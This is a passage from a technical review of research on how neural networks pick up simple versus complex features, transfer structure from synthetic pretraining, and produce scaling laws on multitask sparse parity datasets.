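A harder test combined one strong feature with five weak ones. The strong feature always matched the label and had between 2 and 14 bits, while each weak feature matched it 60% of the time and had 2, 4 or 6 bits. Training lasted 100,000 steps. With 8,000 examples, both networks reached about 99.9% training accuracy but had trouble using the strong feature once it had 10 or more bits. When the weak features had only two bits, the networks had this trouble only when the strong feature had 14 bits.

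With new examples at every step, the networks could no longer succeed by memorising a fixed dataset. The MLP improved in every condition, but the transformer often did worse, and Paren reports that it sometimes struggled to learn anything. A preference for simple features can't fully explain this. The transformer must also have had trouble learning the weak features, because a majority vote of those alone would have beaten chance comfortably.

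In another dataset, the five features ranged from a 4-bit parity that was right 60% of the time to a 12-bit parity that was always right. With 8,000 examples, a small transformer reached almost 78%, slightly below the 80% it could have scored using only the third feature. Nearly all the MLPs of that size overfitted and did much worse. With more data, the MLPs overtook the transformers, but no network came close to 100%.

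These comparisons don't isolate the effect of architecture. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP. Only the transformer used dropout and weight decay, two common ways to limit overfitting, so its resistance to noise may come partly from how Paren trained it. A lack of parameters is less likely to explain its trouble with long features, but the two networks also differed in learning rate and input format.

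The architectures behaved more alike when there were only two features. One was an 8-bit parity that was right 85% of the time, and Paren varied the length and predictivity of the other. With at least 80,000 examples and the transformer's training steps scaled to match, both networks learned to use the better feature in every condition.

### Changing the bias

Besides adding a term to the loss, researchers have tried changing the network's components and the task it trains on. Teney, Jiang and colleagues' *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* changed the activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its weighted input. The standard choice, ReLU, outputs 0 for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. The researchers instead learned a curve for each task, made of straight segments between about 50 points. They alternated between training a new network with the curve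 fixed and adjusting the curve to improve the network's performance on held-out data.

One of their tests used images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. In training, both parts indicated the class. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit and scored 10%, no better than chance, when only the photograph was informative. With an activation function optimised for photographs, networks relied much more on the photograph, but with enough training they went back to relying mainly on the digit. The method also needed validation images in which only the photograph was informative, so the researchers had to know the shortcut in advance.

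Learned activation functions also helped on arithmetic. Networks that used them generalised about ten times faster on addition modulo 27 than networks with ReLU. A single activation function optimised jointly for 22 algorithmic tasks raised average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%. However, Teney and colleagues used only MLPs in these experiments, so the approach still needs to be tested in transformers.

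*Tuning the Implicit Regularizer of Masked Diffusion Language Models* changes the training objective of a transformer that learns the parity of six bits in a 20-bit input. With ordinary training, the network soon memorised the training set but stayed at 50% accuracy on new strings for a long time before it suddenly generalised, a delay known as grokking. In masked-diffusion training, the network learns to predict randomly hidden tokens, which sometimes include the label. With this objective, training and validation accuracy rose almost together.

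The six relevant bits and the label are the only tokens that matter. If exactly one of these seven is hidden, the network can work it out from the other six. Otherwise, it cannot predict any hidden token from the visible ones, so its best output is a neutral guess. The paper argues that training on these unsolvable cases discourages memorisation.

If each token is hidden with probability t, the share of solvable cases is 7t(1 − t)⁶. The researchers drew t at random from a range for each example. The network learned fastest with ranges of 0 to 20% and 0 to 30%, which both make about 31% of cases solvable. Learning was slower and less stable with ranges of 0 to 10% and 0 to 40%, which make 23% and 28% of cases solvable.

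Masking therefore helps a transformer learn a parity sooner. Because this experiment had only one feature to learn, it doesn't show whether masking would also make the transformer rely on a complex core feature instead of a simpler spurious one.

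## What a model carries over from earlier training

The networks in the previous two sections started from random weights. A pretrained model starts with whatever it learned before, which can make a feature easier or harder to learn than it would be for a new network. An experimenter who controls the latent features can measure this effect by training a model on one structure and then seeing how much evidence it needs to adopt another.

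### Counting the evidence

Lovering and colleagues made this count in 2021, starting with a small LSTM that had no pretraining. They trained it on tasks whose core features varied widely in difficulty. Each input was a sequence of ten symbols from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the spurious feature was whether the symbol 2 appeared. The training set began as 200,000 examples, half with both features and half with neither, so either feature alone predicted every label. The researchers then replaced 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the set with spurious-only examples, which are evidence against the shortcut because they contain a 2 but have the label 0.

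They measured how hard a feature is to extract by its description length. Suppose two people have the same inputs but only one has the labels. She sends the labels in blocks, and after each block both people train the same classifier on the labels sent so far and use it to predict the next block. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes log₂(1/p) bits. This is 1 bit at 50%, 0.014 bits at 99% and 6.6 bits at 1%. The description length is the total number of bits sent. It is small if the classifier learns the feature early, which means the feature is highly extractable.

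| Core feature | Shortened example | Description length (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a 1 | 2 4 11 1 4 | 0.29 |
| Begins with a duplicate | 5 5 11 12 2 | 175.74 |
| Contains adjacent duplicates | 11 12 3 3 2 | 242.20 |
| First symbol equals last | 7 2 11 12 7 | 397.64 |

Sending 200,000 labels without a classifier would take 200 kilobits. "Contains a 1" takes about as little as the shortcut, which takes roughly 0.4 kilobits. "First equals last" takes twice as many bits as using no classifier, because classifiers trained on the early blocks overfitted and then gave high probability to wrong labels in later blocks.

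When the core feature was "contains a 1", the network made no errors once 200 training examples, or 0.1% of the training set, contradicted the shortcut. It made errors when the core feature was "first equals last", even with a large share of the training set contradicting the shortcut.

### Extractability in pretrained language models

The same researchers then fine-tuned four pretrained language models, BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2, on 20 datasets of English sentences generated from grammars. Fine-tuning is further training on a specific task, here telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The core features came from three rules of English, such as subject-verb agreement. The spurious features included sentence length, tense and the presence of particular words.

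Each training set started with 2,000 examples. For every dataset, the researchers found the lowest share of spurious-only examples at which the model solved the task almost perfectly. They compared this share with the core feature's relative extractability, defined as the spurious feature's description length divided by the core feature's. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, so models generally needed a smaller share of spurious-only examples when the core feature was relatively easy to extract. When the core feature was easier to extract than the spurious one, T5 learned the core rule without any spurious-only examples. BERT and T5 could learn all 20 core features in isolation, so an inability to learn them doesn't explain the models' reliance on spurious features.

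There is therefore good evidence in this setting that extractability predicts use, but the claim is weaker than it sounds. The researchers computed description lengths by training the whole model, not just a probe on fixed activations, so they were measuring how quickly a model learns each feature alone. That this predicts which feature it learns when both are available is not very surprising. For RoBERTa, the spurious feature's description length alone gave a correlation of −0.73, practically the same as the ratio, while the core feature's gave only 0.14.

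Lovering and colleagues also note that they haven't shown that extractability is the cause. They suggest changing extractability with an intermediate task before fine-tuning. Researchers have since used this method to steer models towards a particular algorithm.

### Pretraining on artificial languages

The experimenter can also choose what the model learns first. In synthetic pretraining, a model trains on artificial sequences that contain no words and then moves on to ordinary text or tasks. Any benefit from the first stage must come from something other than vocabulary or facts about the world.

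In *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, Wu, Li and Liang (2022) compared several artificial pretraining tasks using a 60-million-parameter version of T5. They fine-tuned each model on six tasks, including summarization and code translation, and measured the benefit of pretraining on a scale from 0% for random starting weights to 100% for full pretraining on natural text. LIME, a group of symbol-substitution puzzles inspired by types of logical reasoning, gave 67% of the benefit. A much simpler task called Set, which removes repeated symbols so that "a a c b a b" becomes "a c b", gave 65%. Copying the input gave 46%.

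They then replaced the weights of the model trained on Set with random numbers with the same mean and spread in each weight matrix. This destroys any algorithm stored in the weights, yet the model still achieved 39% of the benefit. More than half of what Set provided may therefore have come from a better scale for the starting weights. Using synthetic data instead of text also didn't save compute, since 10,000 training steps on Wikipedia achieved 77% of the benefit.

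*Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages* (Budnikov and Yamshchikov, 2025) compared models trained on three bracket languages. Brackets were properly nested in the first and could cross in the second. The third also allowed crossing but restricted which brackets could appear in each block of 16 tokens. A model trained on the third language needed changes only to its input and output embeddings (the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back) to handle the second as well as a model trained on it from scratch. Transfer from the second language to the third didn't work as well, which suggests that the third contains the second's structure plus something more.

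None of the three languages prepared the model very well for English. The loss was 2.4 after either of the first two languages and 2.0 after the third, with the embeddings, normalization parameters and last layer retrained, compared with 1.2 for a model trained on English from scratch. On 120 simple fill-in questions, the model trained first on the third language scored only slightly higher than the one trained first on the second, 0.23 against 0.22, while the model trained from scratch scored 0.44.

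Results looked better when the whole model kept learning. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained models on four formal languages before English. The best was k-Shuffle Dyck, in which every bracket must close but different types may cross, as in ([{])}. After this training, a one-billion-parameter model reached the usual loss with 33% fewer tokens. Training on random strings first made the later loss worse than no synthetic training, so the benefit didn't come from extra training steps alone. Hu and colleagues attributed the benefit to hierarchical structure that transformers can learn robustly. Attention heads that the model had used for brackets remained important in tests of English grammar.

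### What later controls rule out

Several groups tested these gains again in 2026. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, trained models on bracket languages and then on one of six European languages, with three random seeds per set-up. For their smallest models, all three seeds showed a gain in 20 of 48 set-ups, all three showed a loss in six, and the seeds disagreed in the other 22. If gains and losses were equally likely, about six set-ups would show three gains. There seems to be an effect, but a single run is poor evidence for it. Gains were most consistent for English, where all three seeds showed a gain in seven of eight set-ups.

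They also expected crossing brackets to help more with text with more crossing grammatical dependencies, but found no stable correlation. This counts against the idea that models transfer the specific structure shared by the two languages.

Starting weights can matter as much as the artificial data. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) trained a model first on neural cellular automata, which are grids of symbols that change according to a randomly generated rule. This reproduced an earlier gain, improving perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 5.4%. When they drew the initial token embeddings from a narrower distribution, the models with and without synthetic training both improved, but the one without it improved more, which closed the gap.

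Stern and colleagues also ran comparisons with total computation held constant, and synthetic data never beat training only on natural text, even when that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens. When they added synthetic training on top of the usual computation, it helped at 50 and 100 million tokens of natural text, but the advantage was gone by 1 billion. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) similarly found that pretraining on each symbolic dataset matched or beat no pretraining, but additional natural text beat all of them by a wide margin.

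The strongest evidence for a lasting benefit comes from Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters and, at 3 billion parameters, continued training to 100 billion tokens. Starting with 500 steps on crossing brackets raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 1.3 points at 3 billion parameters and 0.6 points at 7 billion. In control models, 500 preliminary steps on ordinary text changed the average by at most 0.4 points at any size.

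In all 12 combinations of model size and training data, the models improved at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in the text. Only one combination showed a stable improvement on a grammar test, so the benefit did not appear to be grammatical. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that useful artificial tasks teach models to retrieve a specific earlier position. Training on cellular automata worked about as well as training on crossing brackets. Training on Set, which requires only a record of which symbols have appeared, lowered the benchmark average by 7.2 points.

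The retrieval explanation doesn't account for two earlier results. Set was among the best tasks for the small T5 models in 2022. Hu and colleagues found that a language of exact repetitions, such as 123123, didn't help, although it clearly requires retrieval. The 2022 models had a different architecture and trained on much smaller final datasets, which may explain the first discrepancy.

It is also unclear why these gains lasted when the gains Stern and colleagues measured disappeared. Most set-ups in the larger study had only one run, and all used the same initialization scheme, so better starting weights could explain part of the difference.

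### A circuit that survives the change of language

Researchers can test what transfers by copying parts of a trained model into a new one. *Procedural Pretraining* describes a version that keeps the trained weights of only the attention layers or only the multi-layer perceptrons. Using this kind of test, *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that the useful structure was often in the attention layers, but for some artificial rules it was in the perceptrons.

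In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) traced one benefit of earlier training to a specific circuit. They trained 127-million-parameter models on one dataset, replaced the tokenizer and all token embeddings, and then trained on English. After 10 million words of English, prior training on English lowered perplexity by up to 45%, Turkish by 37% and German by 35%. Sequences of part-of-speech tags lowered it by 20%, and crossing brackets by 11%. Since Turkish and German helped nearly as much as English, most of the early benefit can't have come from knowledge of English.

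The likely candidate was an induction circuit, which completes repeated patterns. In the sequence "a b c a b", one attention head records the preceding token at each position, so the position of c stores the fact that b came before it. At the second b, a head in a later layer finds that position and copies c as the prediction. The circuit works for any tokens, so it can still be useful after the vocabulary changes completely.

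The researchers copied the circuit from a model pretrained on English into a model with random weights. They also did the reverse, randomizing only the circuit in the pretrained model. The table shows how much of the original advantage each model had after 30 million words of further training.

| Parts changed | Copied into a random model | Randomized in the pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 14% | 30% |
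| First layer and six circuit heads | 79% | 6% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |
| Six circuit heads only | 15% | 59% |

The heads do little without the first layer because they depend on a constant signal from it. The random heads are an important control because copying any six heads along with the first layer already recovers 37%. Fittschen and colleagues also built the circuit by hand in a randomly initialized model, using summary statistics from the pretrained model but none of its weights. That model's perplexity was 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the fully pretrained model and 88.4 for a random start. The benefit therefore can't come from knowledge of English hidden in the copied weights.

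The advantage mostly disappeared once models without pretraining formed their own induction circuits, after about 15 to 30 million words. Training on crossing brackets gave a smaller benefit, which peaked before any model had such a circuit. After 300 million words, however, the best bracket-trained model was ahead of the one pretrained on English. Because bracket training produced no induction circuit, the better retrieval that Yamaguchi and colleagues observed probably has another source.

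### Equal loss and unequal transfer

Two models can predict their pretraining data equally well and still differ in how well they transfer. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, using data from artificial grammars whose lowest possible loss they could calculate. They trained one 235-million-parameter transformer normally and another with an extra objective meant to harm transfer without affecting prediction. The losses were 3.204 and 3.206. Linear probes trained to identify a hidden grammar symbol scored 89.9% on the first model's activations and 83.1% on the second's. A classifier given the true prediction probabilities instead of activations scored only 71.2%, even though those probabilities have the lowest possible loss.

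Larger models and models trained for longer also transferred better at nearly the same loss. In each case, better transfer went with flatter minima.

Liu and colleagues proved why flatness can matter for a bracket language. Each string contains equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and a one-layer transformer must fill in one hidden bracket. One solution uses two units to calculate the difference between the two visible counts. Another combines many random features. Both predict every hidden bracket perfectly. The visible counts in this task always differ by one, but in arbitrary strings the difference can be much larger. If the later task is to calculate that difference in arbitrary strings, the counting solution transfers and the random features may not.

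The theorem shows that the flattest solution transfers perfectly with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ after n examples of the new task, which is 99.9% for n = 10. It applies to a simplified transformer and doesn't prove that ordinary training will find the flattest solution. The measured differences in transfer come from the other artificial datasets, not from brackets.

### What a student learns from its teacher

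Knowledge distillation trains a student network to match the outputs of a teacher network. In *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, Wu, Lubana and colleagues changed one latent feature at a time to test whether the student also learns to work in the same way as the teacher. They define a network as using a set of features if its output stays the same when all the other features change.

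In one experiment, each image combined a photograph, a picture of clothing and a box of random pixels whose position could indicate the class. When the box's position indicated the class for both teacher and student, the student learned to use the box and ignored the pictures. But the teacher had the same bias, so this result alone can't show that distillation made the student's mechanism simpler.

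The parity experiment separates the two better. The teacher learned only a hard parity. The student's training data also contained a simpler parity, which matched the hard one on a chosen share of examples. Students learned the hard parity at every share except 100%, though they took longer as the share increased. This was true of both multi-layer perceptrons and a small transformer.

If the two parities always match, the teacher's answers don't reveal which one it uses. When they sometimes differ, the conflict examples can be enough for a network to learn the hard feature, as in the experiments by Qiu and colleagues.

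Jacobian matching changes the distillation objective so that the student is also trained to match how the teacher's output responds to small changes in the input. This sped up learning of the hard parity, but the student still needed some examples on which the simple parity failed.

### Does a good predictor learn the underlying state?

The methods so far mostly ask whether earlier training helps with a particular new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, instead fine-tune a model on many small artificial tasks that depend on the same hidden state. This inductive bias probe works in three steps for a state with a limited number of values:

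1. Assign 0 or 1 at random to each possible state and label a few inputs accordingly.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on those inputs and record its answers on others.
3. Repeat this with many random assignments. Check whether inputs with the same state consistently get the same answer, and whether inputs with different states often get different ones.

Both checks are necessary, since a model that always outputs 1 would pass the first.

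The best-known test trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. The model predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. It was then fine-tuned on 100 small tasks that depended on the Newtonian state, which consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. After fine-tuning, the model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

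Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to predict gravitational force and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. A model given the true state recovered the correct law every time.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer, which may have lacked the information it needed to recover the masses. Gravitational force depends on a planet's mass, but that mass has little effect on the planet's own orbit. The main clue in the positions would be the slight movement of the sun. Jupiter, for example, moves our sun by about 0.005 times the distance between the Earth and the sun, while the model's coordinates were rounded to steps of about 0.014. But a lack of information about mass can't explain why three of the five formulas left out distance, which is clear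 from the positions.

Simpler tasks avoid this problem because the inputs fully determine the state. On a line with five positions, next-token training raised the transformer's score for treating identical states alike from 0.27 to 0.48, where 1 is perfect. Its score for distinguishing different states fell from 0.74 to 0.68. In the board game Othello, the score for identical states stayed at about 0.7 and the score for different states fell from 0.84 to 0.62, even though the pretrained models' top predictions were legal moves about 90% of the time.

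The Othello models seemed to group boards by their legal next moves, which is all they needed to predict a legal move. When fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, they often got some pieces wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. The full board may still be decodable from the activations, but these models didn't readily use it to learn new tasks.

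## What tasks with many features show about scaling

As researchers train larger language models on more data, the average loss usually falls along a smooth power law, called a scaling law. Each time the number of parameters doubles, for example, the loss that a larger model could avoid falls by about the same percentage. Yet particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly at a certain size. The datasets in the previous sections had too few features to show how both patterns can occur together. With hundreds of features, some common and some rare, an experimenter can track each feature as well as the average loss.

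### Multitask sparse parity

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) combined hundreds of sparse parities in one dataset. Each input has one control bit for each task, followed by task bits. Exactly one control bit is 1, and it indicates which task bits determine the label.

Suppose task 2 is the parity of task bits 1 and 5, and task 3 is the parity of task bits 2 and 4. In the input 010 100110, the second control bit is on and task bits 1 and 5 are both 1, so the label is 0. The input 001 100110 has the same task bits, but the third control bit is on. Task bits 2 and 4 are 0 and 1, so the label is 1.

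The main dataset had 500 tasks, each of which was to compute the parity of three out of 100 task bits. The frequency of task k was proportional to k^−1.4, so the most common task made up about 35% of the examples and the rarest about 0.006%. In a batch of 20,000 examples, that is about 6,900 of the most common task and just over one of the rarest.

The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 units. On each task, the loss stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for common tasks than for rare ones. The average loss over all tasks fell smoothly. Networks with more units or more training data learned more of the tasks, roughly from most to least common. Michaud and colleagues conjecture that language models also learn in discrete pieces, which they call quanta.

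### From task frequencies to a scaling law

The scaling law follows from the task frequencies in a few steps. Let the frequency of task k be c × k^−(1+a), where a is a positive number and c makes the frequencies add up to 1. The label of an unlearned parity is a coin toss, which costs 1 bit of loss per example, and a learned parity costs nothing. If a network has learned the first m tasks, its average loss is therefore the share of examples that belong to all the other tasks:

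L(m) = c × Σ k^−(1+a) over all k > m ≈ c × ∫ x^−(1+a) dx from m to ∞ = (c/a) × m^−a

The remaining loss falls as m^−a. The next step is to work out how m depends on the resources available for training:

- If every task takes up the same number of parameters, the number of tasks that fit is proportional to the number of parameters N. The loss then falls as N^−a.
- If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a task, the rarest task it can learn from D examples is the one that appears just that often. Since task m appears about D × c × m^−(1+a) times, m grows as D^(1/(1+a)), and the loss falls as D^−a/(1+a).
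- If the time to learn a task is inversely proportional to its frequency, the same calculation applies to the number of training steps S, and the loss falls as S^−a/(1+a).

With a = 0.4, as in the main dataset, the exponents are 0.4 for parameters and 0.29 for data and steps. Halving the loss then takes 5.7 times as many parameters or 11.3 times as much data.

The arithmetic is simpler with a = 1, where the frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Suppose the network learns task k all at once, after 100k² steps.

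| Tasks learned | Steps | Loss removed by the latest task | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60.8% | 39.2% |
| 2 | 400 | 15.2% | 24.0% |
| 5 | 2,500 | 2.4% | 11.0% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.6% | 5.8% |
| 20 | 40,000 | 0.15% | 3.0% |
| 40 | 160,000 | 0.04% | 1.5% |

From 10,000 steps onwards, quadrupling the number of steps halves the loss, which matches the exponent a/(1+a) = ½. The loss curve consists entirely of jumps, but the later ones are too small to see on a plot.

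In real networks each jump also takes time, which smooths the average further. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained a network on 64 two-bit parities with unequal frequencies. The drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the median drop on a single task.

### Why the measured exponents differ from the predictions

In the original experiments, the loss fell faster with training steps than the derivation implies. For a = 0.4, the measured exponent was about 0.45 instead of 0.29. One reason is that learning time scaled as task frequency to the power −0.81 instead of −1, so rare tasks took less extra time than expected. This would only raise the exponent to 0.35, however.

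The limited number of tasks probably contributes as well. The derivation assumes infinitely many, ever rarer tasks, but a network that has learned all 500 has no loss left. With the same task frequencies, the loss falls with an average exponent of about 0.6 in m between the 10th and the 100th learned task, rather than 0.4.

The parameter exponent was also slightly too low when a was small and too high when a was large. The data exponent was too high when a was small, although the number of tasks learned grew roughly as predicted. Michaud and colleagues suspect that early stopping is the cause, because they measured the loss at the point in training where the average was lowest, and the models learned some rare tasks only after that. This analysis also assumes that more data helps, but it did not always help Paren's transformers on parity.

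Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, replaced the network with a formula whose training they could calculate exactly. The formula already contains the parity function for each task and multiplies it by two adjustable numbers. Training has to raise their product from nearly zero to a target value. The gradient on each number is proportional to the other, so both grow slowly at first, then faster, and level off as the error disappears. This produces a plateau followed by a sudden rise, as in real networks.

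The formula has the same exponents for parameters, data and time, and adds an exponent for computation. If computation is the number of parameters, N, times the number of steps, it is best to train just long enough to learn the rarest task that fits in the model. The number of steps then grows as N^(1+a) and computation as N^(2+a), so the loss falls as computation to the power −a/(2+a). For a = 0.4, that exponent is −0.17.

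To apply the formula to real networks, Nam and colleagues first trained networks with one hidden layer on a single three-bit parity and used the results to set one constant for each resource. The parity took about 22 times as long to learn as in the original formula and required about 800 examples and four hidden units. With these constants, the formula predicted fairly well when similar networks would learn each of five parities with unequal frequencies. In a small transformer, the time before performance on a task began to improve also grew as k^(1+a).

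The fit was weakest for network size. Some networks used their hidden units for a rare task before a more common one, so the results varied a lot between runs. Because the parities are built into the formula, it describes when a network learns them but not how the network finds the right bits.

The predictions can also fail because of the optimiser. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network with Adam on two parities, one ten times as frequent as the other. The network took only about twice as long to learn the rarer parity, and began to improve quickly on it just after learning the common one. They call this the Domino effect.

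A simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient shows how this can happen. While the common task's gradient is large, it determines the sign for nearly every weight. Once that gradient has shrunk, the rare task determines the signs, and the weights move just as fast as before. If the model learns tasks one after another, each in the same amount of time, m grows in proportion to the number of steps S, and the loss falls as S^−a. For a = 0.4, the exponent is 0.4 instead of 0.29.

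Liu and colleagues tested both predictions on multitask sparse parity with four settings of Adam, and neither prediction held precisely under any setting. With the settings that worked best, the exponents tended to lie between the two predictions. The setting also affected the exponent for parameters, which depends only on capacity in the original derivation.

Exponents from real language models don't settle the question either. The original fit for DeepMind's Chinchilla models gave exponents of about 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. If a is 0.34, learning times inversely proportional to frequency imply a data exponent of 0.25, and the Domino effect implies 0.34. The original data exponent of 0.28 is closer to 0.25, but a later fit to the same data gave 0.37, which is closer to 0.34.

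### Parities that build on other parities

The derivation also treats tasks as independent, although many real skills depend on others. Liu and colleagues trained a network on three parities at once: bits 1 and 2, bits 3 and 4, and bits 1 to 4. The network began to make progress on the four-bit parity right after it had learned the two shorter ones. When the researchers replaced the four-bit parity with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which shares no bits with the shorter two, learning took much longer. The network must have built on the shorter parities in some way.

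*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) extends multitask sparse parity by allowing several control bits to be on at once. The label is the parity of all the task bits belonging to the active tasks. The paper uses four tasks, each with four of the 64 task bits, so turning on all four control bits gives a 16-bit parity.

When the training data contained the four simple tasks as well as the combined one, 27 of 40 networks learned the 16-bit parity within two billion examples, most of them in fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on only the combined task learned it within two billion. This fits the search problem described earlier, since there are 635,376 ways to choose four positions out of 64 but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that has learned the four short parities only has to combine their results.

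The successful networks had two hidden layers, so they could compute the short parities in one layer and combine them in the next. With one hidden layer, 19 of 40 networks succeeded, but much more slowly. Training on the simple tasks therefore helps even when the network has no separate layer for combining their results. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and point out that specialised models often do well without broad training, as in self-driving cars.

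Minniti and colleagues arranged their parities in trees. A task at the root of a tree is an ordinary parity. Every other task takes the NAND of its own parity and its parent's answer, which is 0 if both are 1 and 1 otherwise. If they had used parity instead of NAND to combine the two, each task would have reduced to one long parity, and the order of the steps would not have mattered.

In this design, a half-learned task has a recognisable loss. Suppose a task combines its own parity with one that it shares with other tasks, in a way that makes the label 1 three quarters of the time. A network that has learned only this proportion has a loss of 0.81 bits. Once it has learned the task's own parity, its average loss falls to 0.5 bits, because the label is certain when that parity is 0 and equally likely to be 0 or 1 when the parity is 1. The loss on one of the tasks did pause near 0.5 bits,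 then dropped again when the network learned the shared parity.

The order of learning also depended on how often each task appeared in the data. When the dependent tasks appeared 1.1 times as often as their parents, the network learned the parents first. When they appeared five times as often, it learned most of the dependent tasks first, apparently by a more direct route. The target functions were the same in both cases, so knowing which skills logically depend on which is not enough to predict the order.

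The researchers also built datasets in which deeper levels of the tree had more tasks, but each task appeared less often, at rates chosen to produce a power law. With three values of a, the parameter exponents were within 6% of the predictions. The data exponents were off by 10% to 27% and depended on which part of the curve they fitted.

Their derivation allows rarer tasks to need more parameters than common ones. If the number of parameters needed for task k grows as k^d, the parameter exponent becomes a/(1+d). With a = 0.4, the exponent is 0.4 when d = 0 and about 0.27 when d = 0.5. Unless researchers separately measure how many parameters the tasks need, they can explain many different exponents by assuming a suitable d.

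### Why narrow networks miss rare tasks

The original derivation assumes that a small network learns the common tasks and omits the rare ones. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) investigated why this happens and whether longer training can fix it. It used a mixture of 32 regression tasks, in which the network outputs numbers instead of a class.

Each input consists of 1,024 random numbers. The features are weighted sums of these numbers, and no two tasks share a feature. Within a task, the second feature contributes a quarter as much as the first, the third a ninth as much, and so on. The network compresses the input into N numbers, where N is the network's width. All tasks share these N numbers, and each task has its own output layer that calculates the answer from them. The network can therefore retain at most N features in total.

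Huang and colleagues proved that the loss is lowest when a network of width N keeps the N features with the greatest utility, defined as the frequency of the task times the strength of the feature. In an example with two tasks, which have frequencies of 92% and 8%, the common task's features have utilities of 0.92, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.06, and the rare task's strongest feature has a utility of 0.08. A network of width 3 will learn only features of the common task, although it could learn the rare task's main features if it trained on that task alone. A network of width 4 can also learn the rare task's strongest feature.

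Trained networks followed this rule closely. In the simplest version, each task had only one feature, and a network of width N learned almost exactly the N most common tasks. When the researchers made some tasks more complex than others, utility still predicted the order, but frequency alone did not. Training for a million steps, ten times the usual number, didn't help networks at six widths from 8 to 256 learn the remaining tasks.

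In this set-up, leaving out the rare task is the best solution for a narrow network, not a failure of training. To learn the rare task, the network would have to give up a more useful feature, and its average loss would rise.

The process that removes rare features is called interference. A task changes the weights only to the extent that the network still makes errors on it. A wide network soon makes almost no errors on the common tasks, so their gradients fade, leaving the remaining capacity for rare tasks. In a narrow network, some error always remains on the common tasks, so their gradients keep changing the weights and undo whatever the last rare example changed.

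The effect is easy to calculate for a network with one unit and two tasks. One rare example shifts the unit slightly towards the rare task. G updates from the common task then reduce the shift to (1 − 2η)^G of its original size, where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.001, 88% of the shift remains after 64 updates but only 8% after 1,280.

To test this in larger networks, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for 64 to 1,280 steps at a time and then supplied all the missed examples in one batch, so the total number of rare examples was the same for every gap. Networks of every width retained less of the rare task when the gaps were longer, but retention fell much more steeply in narrow networks. These learned a little from each batch and forgot nearly all of it before the next, whereas wide networks retained enough to build on. Capacity alone can't explain this, because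 changing the gap did not change the utilities, and therefore did not change the best set of features.

### Injecting artificial tasks into language-model training

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in language models. They trained models with the open-source OLMo design in five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted short sequences from an artificial task into this text.

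The researchers chose 100 tokens at random and assigned each a hidden value from 0 to 99. Each sequence contains two of these tokens and a label. In the comparison task, the label indicates whether the first value is smaller than the second. In "address analyze pony", for example, "pony" indicates that the value of "address" is smaller than the value of "analyze". In the modular addition task, the label is the token whose value is the sum of the other two tokens' values, with 100 subtracted if the sum is 100 or more. For example, 70 and 50 give 20. The researchers held out half of the 10,000 possible pairs for testing.

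The injection frequency ranged from 7.8×10⁻³ (roughly 1,000 sequences per batch) to 2.4×10⁻⁸ (one sequence every ten batches). At the lowest frequency, a run of 50,000 batches contains only about 5,000 injected sequences, which is as many as there are training pairs.

Larger models learned the tasks from less frequent examples than smaller models did, and they did better on held-out pairs. On modular addition, only the larger models with frequent examples went from memorising the training pairs to solving new ones.

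To check whether larger models simply learn everything faster, the researchers also compared models with the same loss on ordinary text. At frequencies from 2.4×10⁻⁶ to 2.4×10⁻⁵, models of all sizes then had about the same loss on the comparison task, so size affected only how fast they learned. At 2.4×10⁻⁷, or one sequence per batch, the smaller models' task loss levelled off while their loss on ordinary text was still falling. The larger models continued to improve on both.

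The spacing of the examples also affected the task loss, which was higher when the gaps were long. The researchers inserted one sequence in every batch, or 10 in every tenth batch, and so on up to 100 in every hundredth, so the total was always the same.

The researchers looked inside the models for the hidden order of the 100 tokens. They used distributed alignment search, a form of activation patching that finds and replaces only a small part of the activations. In a model that had learned the comparison task, replacing the activations along a single direction in the first layer changed the answer as expected 96% of the time. The model was therefore using this direction to compare values.

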